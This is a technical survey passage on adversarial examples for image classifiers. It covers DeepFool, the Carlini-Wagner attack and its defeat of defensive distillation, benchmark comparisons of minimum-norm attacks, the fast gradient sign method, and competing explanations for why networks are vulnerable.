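
The adversarial images transfer between models, but unevenly. Those made against the 100-100 network give the strongly decayed linear classifier an error rate of 21.1%, about the same as its 21.2% on the original images, but they raise the weakly decayed classifier's error from 6.7% to 28.9%. The highest transfer rates come from the most heavily distorted images, which were made against the strongly decayed classifier. The size of the distortion alone can't explain these rates, because noise twice as large, with a standard deviation of 0.3, fools the 100-100 network only 5% of the time.

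All six models had learned from the same images, so Szegedy and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they varied the training data too. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with 123 and 456. They trained a third network, with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units, on the second half. The three networks misclassified between 2.1% and 2.5% of unaltered test images.

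Test images altered to fool the first network also fooled the second, which was trained on the same data, 26.2% of the time. They fooled the third, which was trained on separate data, only 5.9% of the time. Szegedy et al. then enlarged the perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. The two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same size caused error rates below 3% in all the networks. Networks trained on separate data are therefore vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions, but the smallest change that fools one network is usually too small to fool another. An attacker who wants the examples to transfer should make a larger change than the minimum, as Biggio and colleagues had recommended for a different reason.

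Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. A small MNIST network trained with both altered images and altered outputs of its inner layers had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that such training was impractical at the time because each example needed a separate optimization that took a lot of computation.

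### DeepFool: step to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dropped both the target label and the constant c. Their attack looks for the nearest boundary with any other class. In a two-class linear classifier, this has an exact solution. The classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of the score, so the boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest way there is straight along the weights:

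r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the earlier two-pixel example, the pixels are (0.5, 0.2), the weights are (2, −3) and the score is 0.4. Here b is 0 and ‖w‖₂² is 4 + 9 = 13, so r = −(0.4/13) · (2, −3) = (−0.062, 0.092). The new pixels are about (0.438, 0.292), where the score is zero. The perturbation's L2 length is 0.4/√13 = 0.111. Reaching zero by changing only the second pixel would require increasing it by 0.133. To cross the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02, which brings the score to −0.008 and changes the label.

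The boundary of a neural network is curved, so DeepFool replaces the score with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the zero line of that approximation and repeats. Suppose the score is x₁² + x₂² − 0.25, so that the boundary is a circle of radius 0.5. The attack starts at (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1 from the centre:

1. The score is 0.75 and its gradient is (1.2, 1.6). The formula gives a step of (−0.225, −0.3) to the point (0.375, 0.5), at distance 0.625 from the centre.
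2. The score is now 0.141 and the gradient is (0.75, 1). The next step leads to (0.308, 0.41), at distance 0.513.
3. A third step leads to distance 0.5001, practically on the boundary.

The total perturbation is just under 0.5, which is the true shortest distance. Multiplying it by 1.02 takes the point across.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class by dividing the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. If one rival's logit is 2 lower than the current class's and the gradient difference has length 4, the boundary is about 0.5 away. If another rival's logit is 3 lower but the gradient difference has length 10, the boundary is about 0.3 away. DeepFool would step towards the second rival, despite its lower logit, and then recalculate all the distances.

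Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's L2 length as a fraction of the image's own length. The next table compares DeepFool with the L-BFGS attack and with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, on three standard networks, with the time per image in brackets:

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
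| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | not reported | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS was speed, as its perturbations were only slightly smaller. It usually needed fewer than three steps, which made measuring robustness on ImageNet practical. But each step moves toward the boundary estimated to be nearest to the current point, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

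They also found that training on oversized perturbations can make a network less robust. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool's examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust, but robustness fell when they doubled or tripled the perturbations. Their explanation was that larger changes can turn one digit into another, which they illustrated with a 1 that becomes a 7.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

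Carlini and Wagner returned to the weighted sum of Szegedy and colleagues and changed nearly every part of it. Their L2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation and g is a loss that reaches zero once the target label wins. Here c multiplies the loss instead of the size, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that the choice could make a threefold difference to the size of the perturbations. Cross-entropy, the most common choice until then, did worst. They explain that the target class's probability is almost zero near the original image and hardly responds to changes there, so c, the weight on the loss relative to the distance term, must be huge for the attack to make progress. For one loss with this problem, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and one half at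 the closest adversarial example. A c large enough for the first step is then about a million times too large for the last, and the distance term has almost no effect.

The logits behave better. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost steadily, so the same c works all the way. The loss they settled on uses the gap between the target's logit Z_t and the highest of the others:

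g(x′) = max( max{Z_i : i ≠ t} − Z_t , −κ )

With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the gap is 1 if the target is dog and 2 if it is horse. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and from then on the attack only makes the perturbation smaller. With a larger κ, such as 20, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 20 above all the others.

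Each pixel of the altered image must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping values that leave this range can interfere with optimizers that build up momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimize w, which can be any number. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays within its range. For example, a w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. This substitution let them use Adam, a fast optimizer with no built-in way to handle limits, but it did little to improve the results. With their chosen loss and random targets on MNIST, clipping after each step gave perturbations about 2% smaller than the tanh method did.

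The attack chooses c through 20 rounds of binary search, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. Each round takes up to 10,000 steps with Adam, so a single image can need 200,000 steps. The attack then rounds the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file. If rounding makes the attack fail, it repairs the image by adjusting one pixel at a time.

Carlini and Wagner built two more attacks using the same loss. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. The L-infinity version penalizes only changes above a threshold, which it lowers by 10% after each success. Penalizing only the largest change didn't work, because the largest change would keep alternating between two pixels.

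The L2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. With the easiest wrong label as the target, its average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the distances were 0.17 and 0.85, and on ImageNet 0.32 and 0.91. It could also target a particular label, which DeepFool can't. On ImageNet, the L-infinity version could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. However, the L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

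### Why it defeated defensive distillation

The attack became famous for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that had looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had used it to reduce the success rate of an earlier attack from 95% to below 0.5%. The method first trains a network with a modified softmax that divides all logits by a constant T, called the temperature, often 100. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. In use, the second network runs with T = 1.

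The second network's logits are divided by 100 during training, so it learns logits about 100 times larger than usual to give confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the division is removed, the softmax receives these large logits directly. If ordinary logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, the last class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero. The gradient of the probabilities often rounds to zero as well, so an attack that relies on it cannot change the original image.

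The logit-margin loss skips the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish. The Carlini-Wagner attacks using this loss succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the L2 distance for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say it adds almost no value, which slightly understates the increase on CIFAR-10, but the changes to the images were still tiny. On MNIST, they tested distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

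L-BFGS, an older attack, worked again against distilled networks when Carlini and Wagner gave it their better loss or divided the logits by T before the softmax. Distillation had barely moved the decision boundary and had mostly made it harder for attacks to reach. The gradient-sign method still failed after the division, and they couldn't explain why.

They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by attacking an ordinary network with a large κ and feeding the resulting images to the distilled one. With κ = 40, nearly all of the examples transferred. Between two ordinary MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, κ = 20 was enough. Szegedy and colleagues had also seen more transfer when they stretched their perturbations.

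### Which attacks find the smallest changes now

Later attacks mostly try to find equally small perturbations with far less computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack's score measures how close it comes to these combined best results over all perturbation sizes, and a score of 100% means it matches them on every image.

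On CIFAR-10, the highest scores were:

- L0: σ-zero, 98.4%
- L1: PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), 93.2%
- L2: DDN (decoupled direction and norm), 92.9%
- L-infinity: the targeted form of APGD (auto-projected gradient descent), 97.6%

The same attacks led on ImageNet, except that APGD narrowly overtook PDPGD in L1. DDN and the closely related FMN (fast minimum-norm) keep a radius around the original image, shrinking it after each success and enlarging it after each failure. This lets them approach the boundary in one run, without searching for a constant c. Nearly all the leading attacks also rescale the gradient so its size doesn't determine the step length, and most take smaller steps towards the end.

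The older attacks did poorly. DeepFool scored at most 41% in L2 on CIFAR-10, probably because it stops at the first label change and never uses its remaining passes to shrink the perturbation. The L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner scored 62.5%, while the L2 version was in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The limit of 2,000 passes disadvantages an attack designed for up to 200,000 steps, so these scores are weak evidence of what it can find with unlimited time. Scores also depend on the implementation. APGD scored 90.9% in L1 with its original code but only about 26% in another library, which restarted the attack five times and used up the passes too early.

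No single attack reached 100%, which suggests combining them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of passes among seven minimum-norm attacks. The algorithm relied mainly on σ-zero in L0, on a new minimum-norm version of APGD in L1, and on that version together with PDPGD in L-infinity. In L2 it gave most passes to PDGD, a relative of PDPGD, and none to DDN, the L2 leader in AttackBench, so the best attack to run alone is evidently not always the most useful one to add to a group.

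With 12,000 passes per image, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test, on all 13 defended models that Scionis and colleagues set aside for the comparison. At the usual L2 budgets, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. The L-infinity combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models at the usual budgets. Researchers have tuned L-infinity attacks the longest.

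All seven attacks need useful gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks can't fairly test a defence that hides its gradients, as defensive distillation did.

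## The fast gradient sign method and the argument that linearity explains it

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image in one step, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack can take 200,000. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced FGSM in 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They based it on their theory that tiny changes fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear functions. Later researchers have found several faults in this theory, but the attack works whether or not the theory is right.

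### One step from a linearized loss

Suppose an attacker has a picture x with the correct label y and an L-infinity budget ε, so each pixel value may move by at most ε. The aim is to raise the loss as far as possible. Close to x, the loss is approximately

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

where η is the perturbation and g is the input gradient at x. This approximation treats the loss as linear, which means that the gradient stays the same everywhere within the budget.

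Each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can choose each ηᵢ separately. The term gᵢηᵢ can't exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value if ηᵢ is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

η = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the linearized loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). A pixel with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient, because the L-infinity norm only registers the largest change.

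The best step depends on which norm limits the change. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule and notes that the best step under an L2 budget follows the gradient itself. The earlier two-pixel model, with weights (2, −3), pixels (0.5, 0.2) and a score of 0.4, shows the difference. A sign step that lowers the score darkens the first pixel by ε and brightens the second by ε, so the score falls by 5ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.08. DeepFool's change for the same picture was (−0.062, 0.092), which is slightly smaller than the sign step in L2 (0.111 against 0.113) but larger in L-infinity (0.092 against 0.08).

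For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly optimal. This model computes a linear score s = w·x + b and has two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(−ys)), which always rises as ys falls. The attacker only has to lower ys as far as possible, and since the score really is linear, no approximation is involved. The best change is η = −εy · sign(w), and the loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − ys)),

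where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (The paper prints this formula with y multiplying ε‖w‖₁ as well, which is correct only for y = 1.) Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so the sign step is the best one only for the linear approximation.

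### Aiming at a chosen label

To make the model return a particular label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of loss(x, t)).

With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are the same, because making one label less likely makes the other more likely. With more classes, they usually differ. The untargeted step lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the image tends to end up in the wrong class that was already most probable.

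Goodfellow and his co-authors started from random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, this made the network classify the noise as the chosen class every time for "frog" and "truck" and 24.7% of the time for "airplane", with an average of 75.3% over the ten classes. People see only noise in these pictures, so they are the same kind of image as the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, but they take a handful of attempts to make instead of tens of thousands of generations of evolution.

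### How tiny changes add up

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a linear model gives each value a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Suppose also that the attacker may change each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If each change has the same sign as its weight, it raises the score by 0.01/255, and all the changes together raise it by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9.

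If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is √150,528 ≈ 388 times a single contribution, or about 0.015. The aligned perturbation moves the score about 388 times as far, even though both perturbations have the same size in every norm. If the score is the difference between two logits, a shift of 5.9 multiplies the odds of one class over the other by about 366. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could fool networks with changes much smaller than the random noise that the same networks tolerated.

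### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and his co-authors fooled a wide variety of models with the method. In a maxout network, listed in the table below, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
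| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The budgets are not comparable across datasets. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change that is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. On an ImageNet photograph, the label changed at 0.007, which is the smallest step in an 8-bit image on the network's input scale.

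An RBF network, which is confident only near certain stored points, did better. It mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. All these numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the sign method needs perturbations 5 to 25 times as large as DeepFool's.

Because the method takes so little computation, it made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for the attacked image, and recomputed the attack as the weights changed. The network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on sign-method examples and from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% on ordinary test digits. Training with random noise of the same L-infinity size gave almost no protection. The error rate on attacked images was 86.2% when the noise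 moved each pixel by exactly plus or minus ε and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later showed that when ε is small, this training teaches the network to keep its input gradient small. The attacked image's loss is approximately the original loss plus ε‖g‖₁, so the average of the two losses is the original loss plus half of ε‖g‖₁. However, the 17.9% error rate is for a single one-step attack. Attacks that take repeated steps are considerably stronger, so the remaining 82.1% is not a robust accuracy by today's standards. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

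### The linearity argument

The explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has four parts:

1. A classifier should ignore changes that are too small for the image format to record, such as anything below 1/255 of the range.
2. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, changes of size ε can move the score by ε·m·n. This grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.
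3. Deep networks behave almost linearly. Engineers prefer ReLU and maxout units because near-linear functions are easy to train, and they tune older, S-shaped units to stay in their straight middle section.
4. An attack designed for a linear model should therefore also fool a deep network. It should often fool several networks at once, because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

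The attack's success supports the linearity argument, as does the way the logits behave as ε grows. In one test on a maxout network, the logits changed almost linearly with ε along the sign direction, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the space of images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers.

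Goodfellow and his co-authors also tested whether the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging several networks would remove. When they averaged twelve maxout networks, an attack on the whole group still gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack on just one member gave the group an error rate of 87.9%.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tested the claim about similar weights by making adversarial examples against a maxout network and giving them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the simpler model made a mistake, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. The difference fits the theory. But 54.3% is far more than one in nine, the rate for random choices among the wrong labels. They attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network, but both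 networks may instead have learned the same patterns in the data.

The first premise is reasonable, but the MNIST experiments don't test it, because a change of 0.25 spans about 64 of an image file's brightness levels. The other premises have drawn more criticism.

### Do more pixels make a model more vulnerable?

Under the ε·m·n formula, the change in a unit's output is proportional to the number of inputs n only if the average weight size m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m shrinks as n grows, because engineers normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√n to keep a unit's output from growing with the number of inputs. The change is then about ε·n/√n = ε√n. For ε = 1/255, that is 0.11 for a 784-pixel digit and 1.5 for the 150,528-value photograph, which is 14 times as much instead of 192 times.

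They proved that the square-root rule holds for a wide class of untrained networks, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, the rule persisted after training but weakened and eventually vanished under strong regularization, which adds penalties that reduce the network's sensitivity.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised a more basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If an image has more pixels, and the pixels and weights keep the same distribution, the model's ordinary score grows along with the change the attack causes, so the attack's relative effect stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small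 images and 31 for the large ones, which in both cases is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

The two findings are compatible. Random weights are unrelated to the picture, so the ordinary score stays about the same size as pixels are added, while the attack's effect on the score grows with each one. When a classifier has learned a smooth shape, its ordinary score grows as fast as the attack's effect. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers were also quite strongly regularized, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the effect of image size disappear under that condition. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Small aligned changes do add up, but more pixels do not make every classifier more vulnerable.

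### A linear model with no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right the same weight. To move a black-class image to the boundary, an attacker has to brighten the whole right half to grey, and by then people can't tell which class it belongs to either. Brightening it further moves it towards real members of the white class.

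The classifier is perfectly linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and many inputs are not enough to produce adversarial examples. The weights must also point in a direction that doesn't match the difference people see. The linear theory explains how small changes along such a direction add up, but not why a network learns to rely on that direction.

Even when linear classifiers have adversarial examples, they may look different from those of a deep network. On MNIST, the perturbations against linear models were visible and resembled the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The perturbation against GoogLeNet was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed on its own.

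### How close to linear are deep networks?

If a network's loss were exactly linear, no attack could do better than the sign method, because a second gradient would be the same as the first. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that repeated steps do better than a single one, so curvature must matter. The linear theory also failed a direct test on feature-matching attacks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

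However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the input gradient closely predicted vulnerability, even to attacks with many steps. DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps, which also suggests only mild curvature.

The most rigorous support for near-linearity is a theorem from 2026. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Amit Daniely and Idan Mehalel prove that, for a convolutional network with random weights and two possible labels, a single gradient step changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. The L2 length of the step is typically about 1/√n of the image's own length, times a constant that depends on the architecture, where n is the number of values in the image. For an image with 150,528 values, 1/√n is about 1/388. In general, no attack can change the label with a much smaller perturbation.

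The proof rests on three facts about such a network:

- The score is at most some constant a.
- The gradient has a length of at least C at the original image.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope along the step therefore never drops below 2C/3, so the score falls by at least 4a/3, more than a, over a distance of 2a/C. For example, if a and C are both 1, a step of length 2 lowers the score by at least 4/3, so a positive score of 1 or less becomes negative. The third fact is a precise form of the linearity premise, because it means the gradient hardly changes over the distance the attack needs.

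The theorem covers only untrained networks, so it shows that such networks start out vulnerable, not that they remain vulnerable after training. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen too much from one to the next, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. They suggest that trained networks may return to something like their initial state outside the training set, which could make the theorem relevant to them too.

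### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary that separates the classes on this sheet can tilt until it is nearly parallel to the sheet without changing the label of any real image. Every real image then lies close to the boundary, but only in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

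Suppose the average images of two classes each lie at a distance of 1 from an upright boundary, on opposite sides, and the data have no spread in some second direction. If the boundary tilts by 81 degrees towards that direction, every image keeps its label, but the distance from each average to the boundary falls to cos 81° ≈ 0.16. If the variance in the second direction is instead one millionth of the variance across the upright boundary, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the images. Random noise in a high-dimensional space rarely pushes an image across such a boundary, because it rarely points towards the boundary.

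In tests on 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt from the boundary halfway between the two average images. It was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularization and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between, so the most tilted classifiers were overfitting, that is, fitting accidents of the training sample. The perturbations that fooled these classifiers were small and noisy, like those that fool deep networks. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

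The geometric argument is correct for linear classifiers, but its extension to deep networks was a hypothesis, and later evidence has tended to weaken the claim about overfitting.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that is true of the data. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong label and altered the image slightly, by at most 0.5 in L2, so that a standard network returned that label.
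2. They gave the altered image the wrong label. A picture that everyone sees as a dog might now be labelled "cat".
3. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The second network labelled 63.3% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. It would have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were only accidents of the first network. In a stricter experiment, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible content would lower its test accuracy. It still labelled 43.7% correctly. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the stricter one.

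Ilyas and colleagues conclude that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label in unseen images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Networks trained separately on similar data learn many of the same patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

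The theoretical model can be reduced to two measurements. In one class, the first measurement averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the other class, the averages are −1 and −0.1, with the same standard deviations. The measurements are equally informative, but the best classifier gives the second ten times the weight of the first to make up for its smaller scale. Using both measurements instead of one raises accuracy from 84% to 92% but cuts the distance from a class average to the decision boundary from 1 to 0.2.

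This is also boundary tilting, since the boundary leans towards a direction in which the data vary little, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new images. Tanay and Griffin had allowed for this case and distinguished it from overfitting. The experiment with wrong labels indicates that much of the tilt in deep networks is useful in this way. It also gives a reason for a network to put weight on directions that people ignore, which the linearity argument does not provide.

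*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary image features, because a network can't learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, so the two may not separate cleanly. Ilyas and colleagues say adversarial examples may also have other causes, and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images.

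### Two kinds of weakness in one network

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how many adversarial examples use features of the data and how many exploit a flaw in one particular network, which they call an adversarial bug. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. If an adversarial example also changes the average output of these four, it probably uses a feature of the data. If their output stays almost the same, the example exploits a bug. The score is 0 if the four networks' output is the same for the original and altered images, and 1 if it differs as much as it does between ordinary images of the two classes.

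On CIFAR-10, the mix depended heavily on the L-infinity budget:

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful changes are mostly bugs, while attacks with the common budget of 8/255 almost always change features that other networks use too. Bugs are also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples that Crawford and colleagues designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original label.

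Bugs lie where the loss curves sharply, so the linear theory describes them poorly. Training that flattens the loss with respect to the network's weights reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to alter data features, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled that size.

The cutoff of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. The score measures only transfer, which the linear theory also predicts, so a high score cannot distinguish that theory from the data-feature explanation. Retraining provides better evidence for data features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong labels, the new networks reached 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy. Networks trained on examples designed not to transfer reached 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

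### Crowded features and oversized classes

Two recent explanations concern how a network represents its classes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) study networks that store more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also affects others. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents five classes as evenly spaced directions. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for the third class raises the second class's score by 0.03 and lowers the first class's by 0.08, although that evidence has nothing to do with either class.

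In small linear networks of this kind, Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best perturbation from the arrangement of the features. A standard attack found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. Because these networks are linear, the result adds to the linearity argument by showing one way irrelevant inputs acquire weight. Stevinson and colleagues present such crowding as sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not necessary.

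Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on the cause of adversarial examples. They propose that networks accept far too many pictures as members of each class. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that a network assigned to one class with more than 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to nearly any picture, so a small change is enough to move the picture into it.

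Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. This correlation may not be causal, because most of the networks had gone through adversarial training, which might separately reduce the sets' dimension and raise robust accuracy.

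## Repeated gradient steps and how robustness is tested today

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel value by the full budget. If the loss curves, that gradient may become inaccurate well before the end of the step. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They usually lower a model's accuracy much further. But they stop making progress against some defences, so researchers now test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

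### Why one step can fail

Take a two-pixel image with values (0.5, 0.2) and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Let a and b be the changes to the first and second pixel, and suppose that the model labels the image correctly as long as the score

s = 0.15 − 2a − b + 20ab

is positive. At the original image, the gradient of the score is (−2, −1), so the sign method brightens both pixels by 0.1. If the score were linear, it would fall to 0.15 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.15 and the label would change. But the curved term adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2, which leaves the score at 0.05 and the label correct.

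The model is not robust, though. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1 gives a score of −0.15. The sign method misses this change because it uses only the gradient at the original image, and the second pixel's effect reverses once the first pixel has brightened by more than 0.05.

### The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the sign step with a small step size, which they called the basic iterative method. After each step, they clip every pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the range of an image file:

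new value = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)),

where x is the original value and x′ is the value after the step. With a budget of 8, a value that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. Kurakin and his co-authors moved each value by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16.

They compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved the network's accuracy even at a budget of 2, but increasing the budget had little further effect until about 32. Beyond that, accuracy slowly fell towards zero because the perturbation was making the images unrecognizable to people too. The iterative method fooled the network more often at every budget below 48, with much finer changes.

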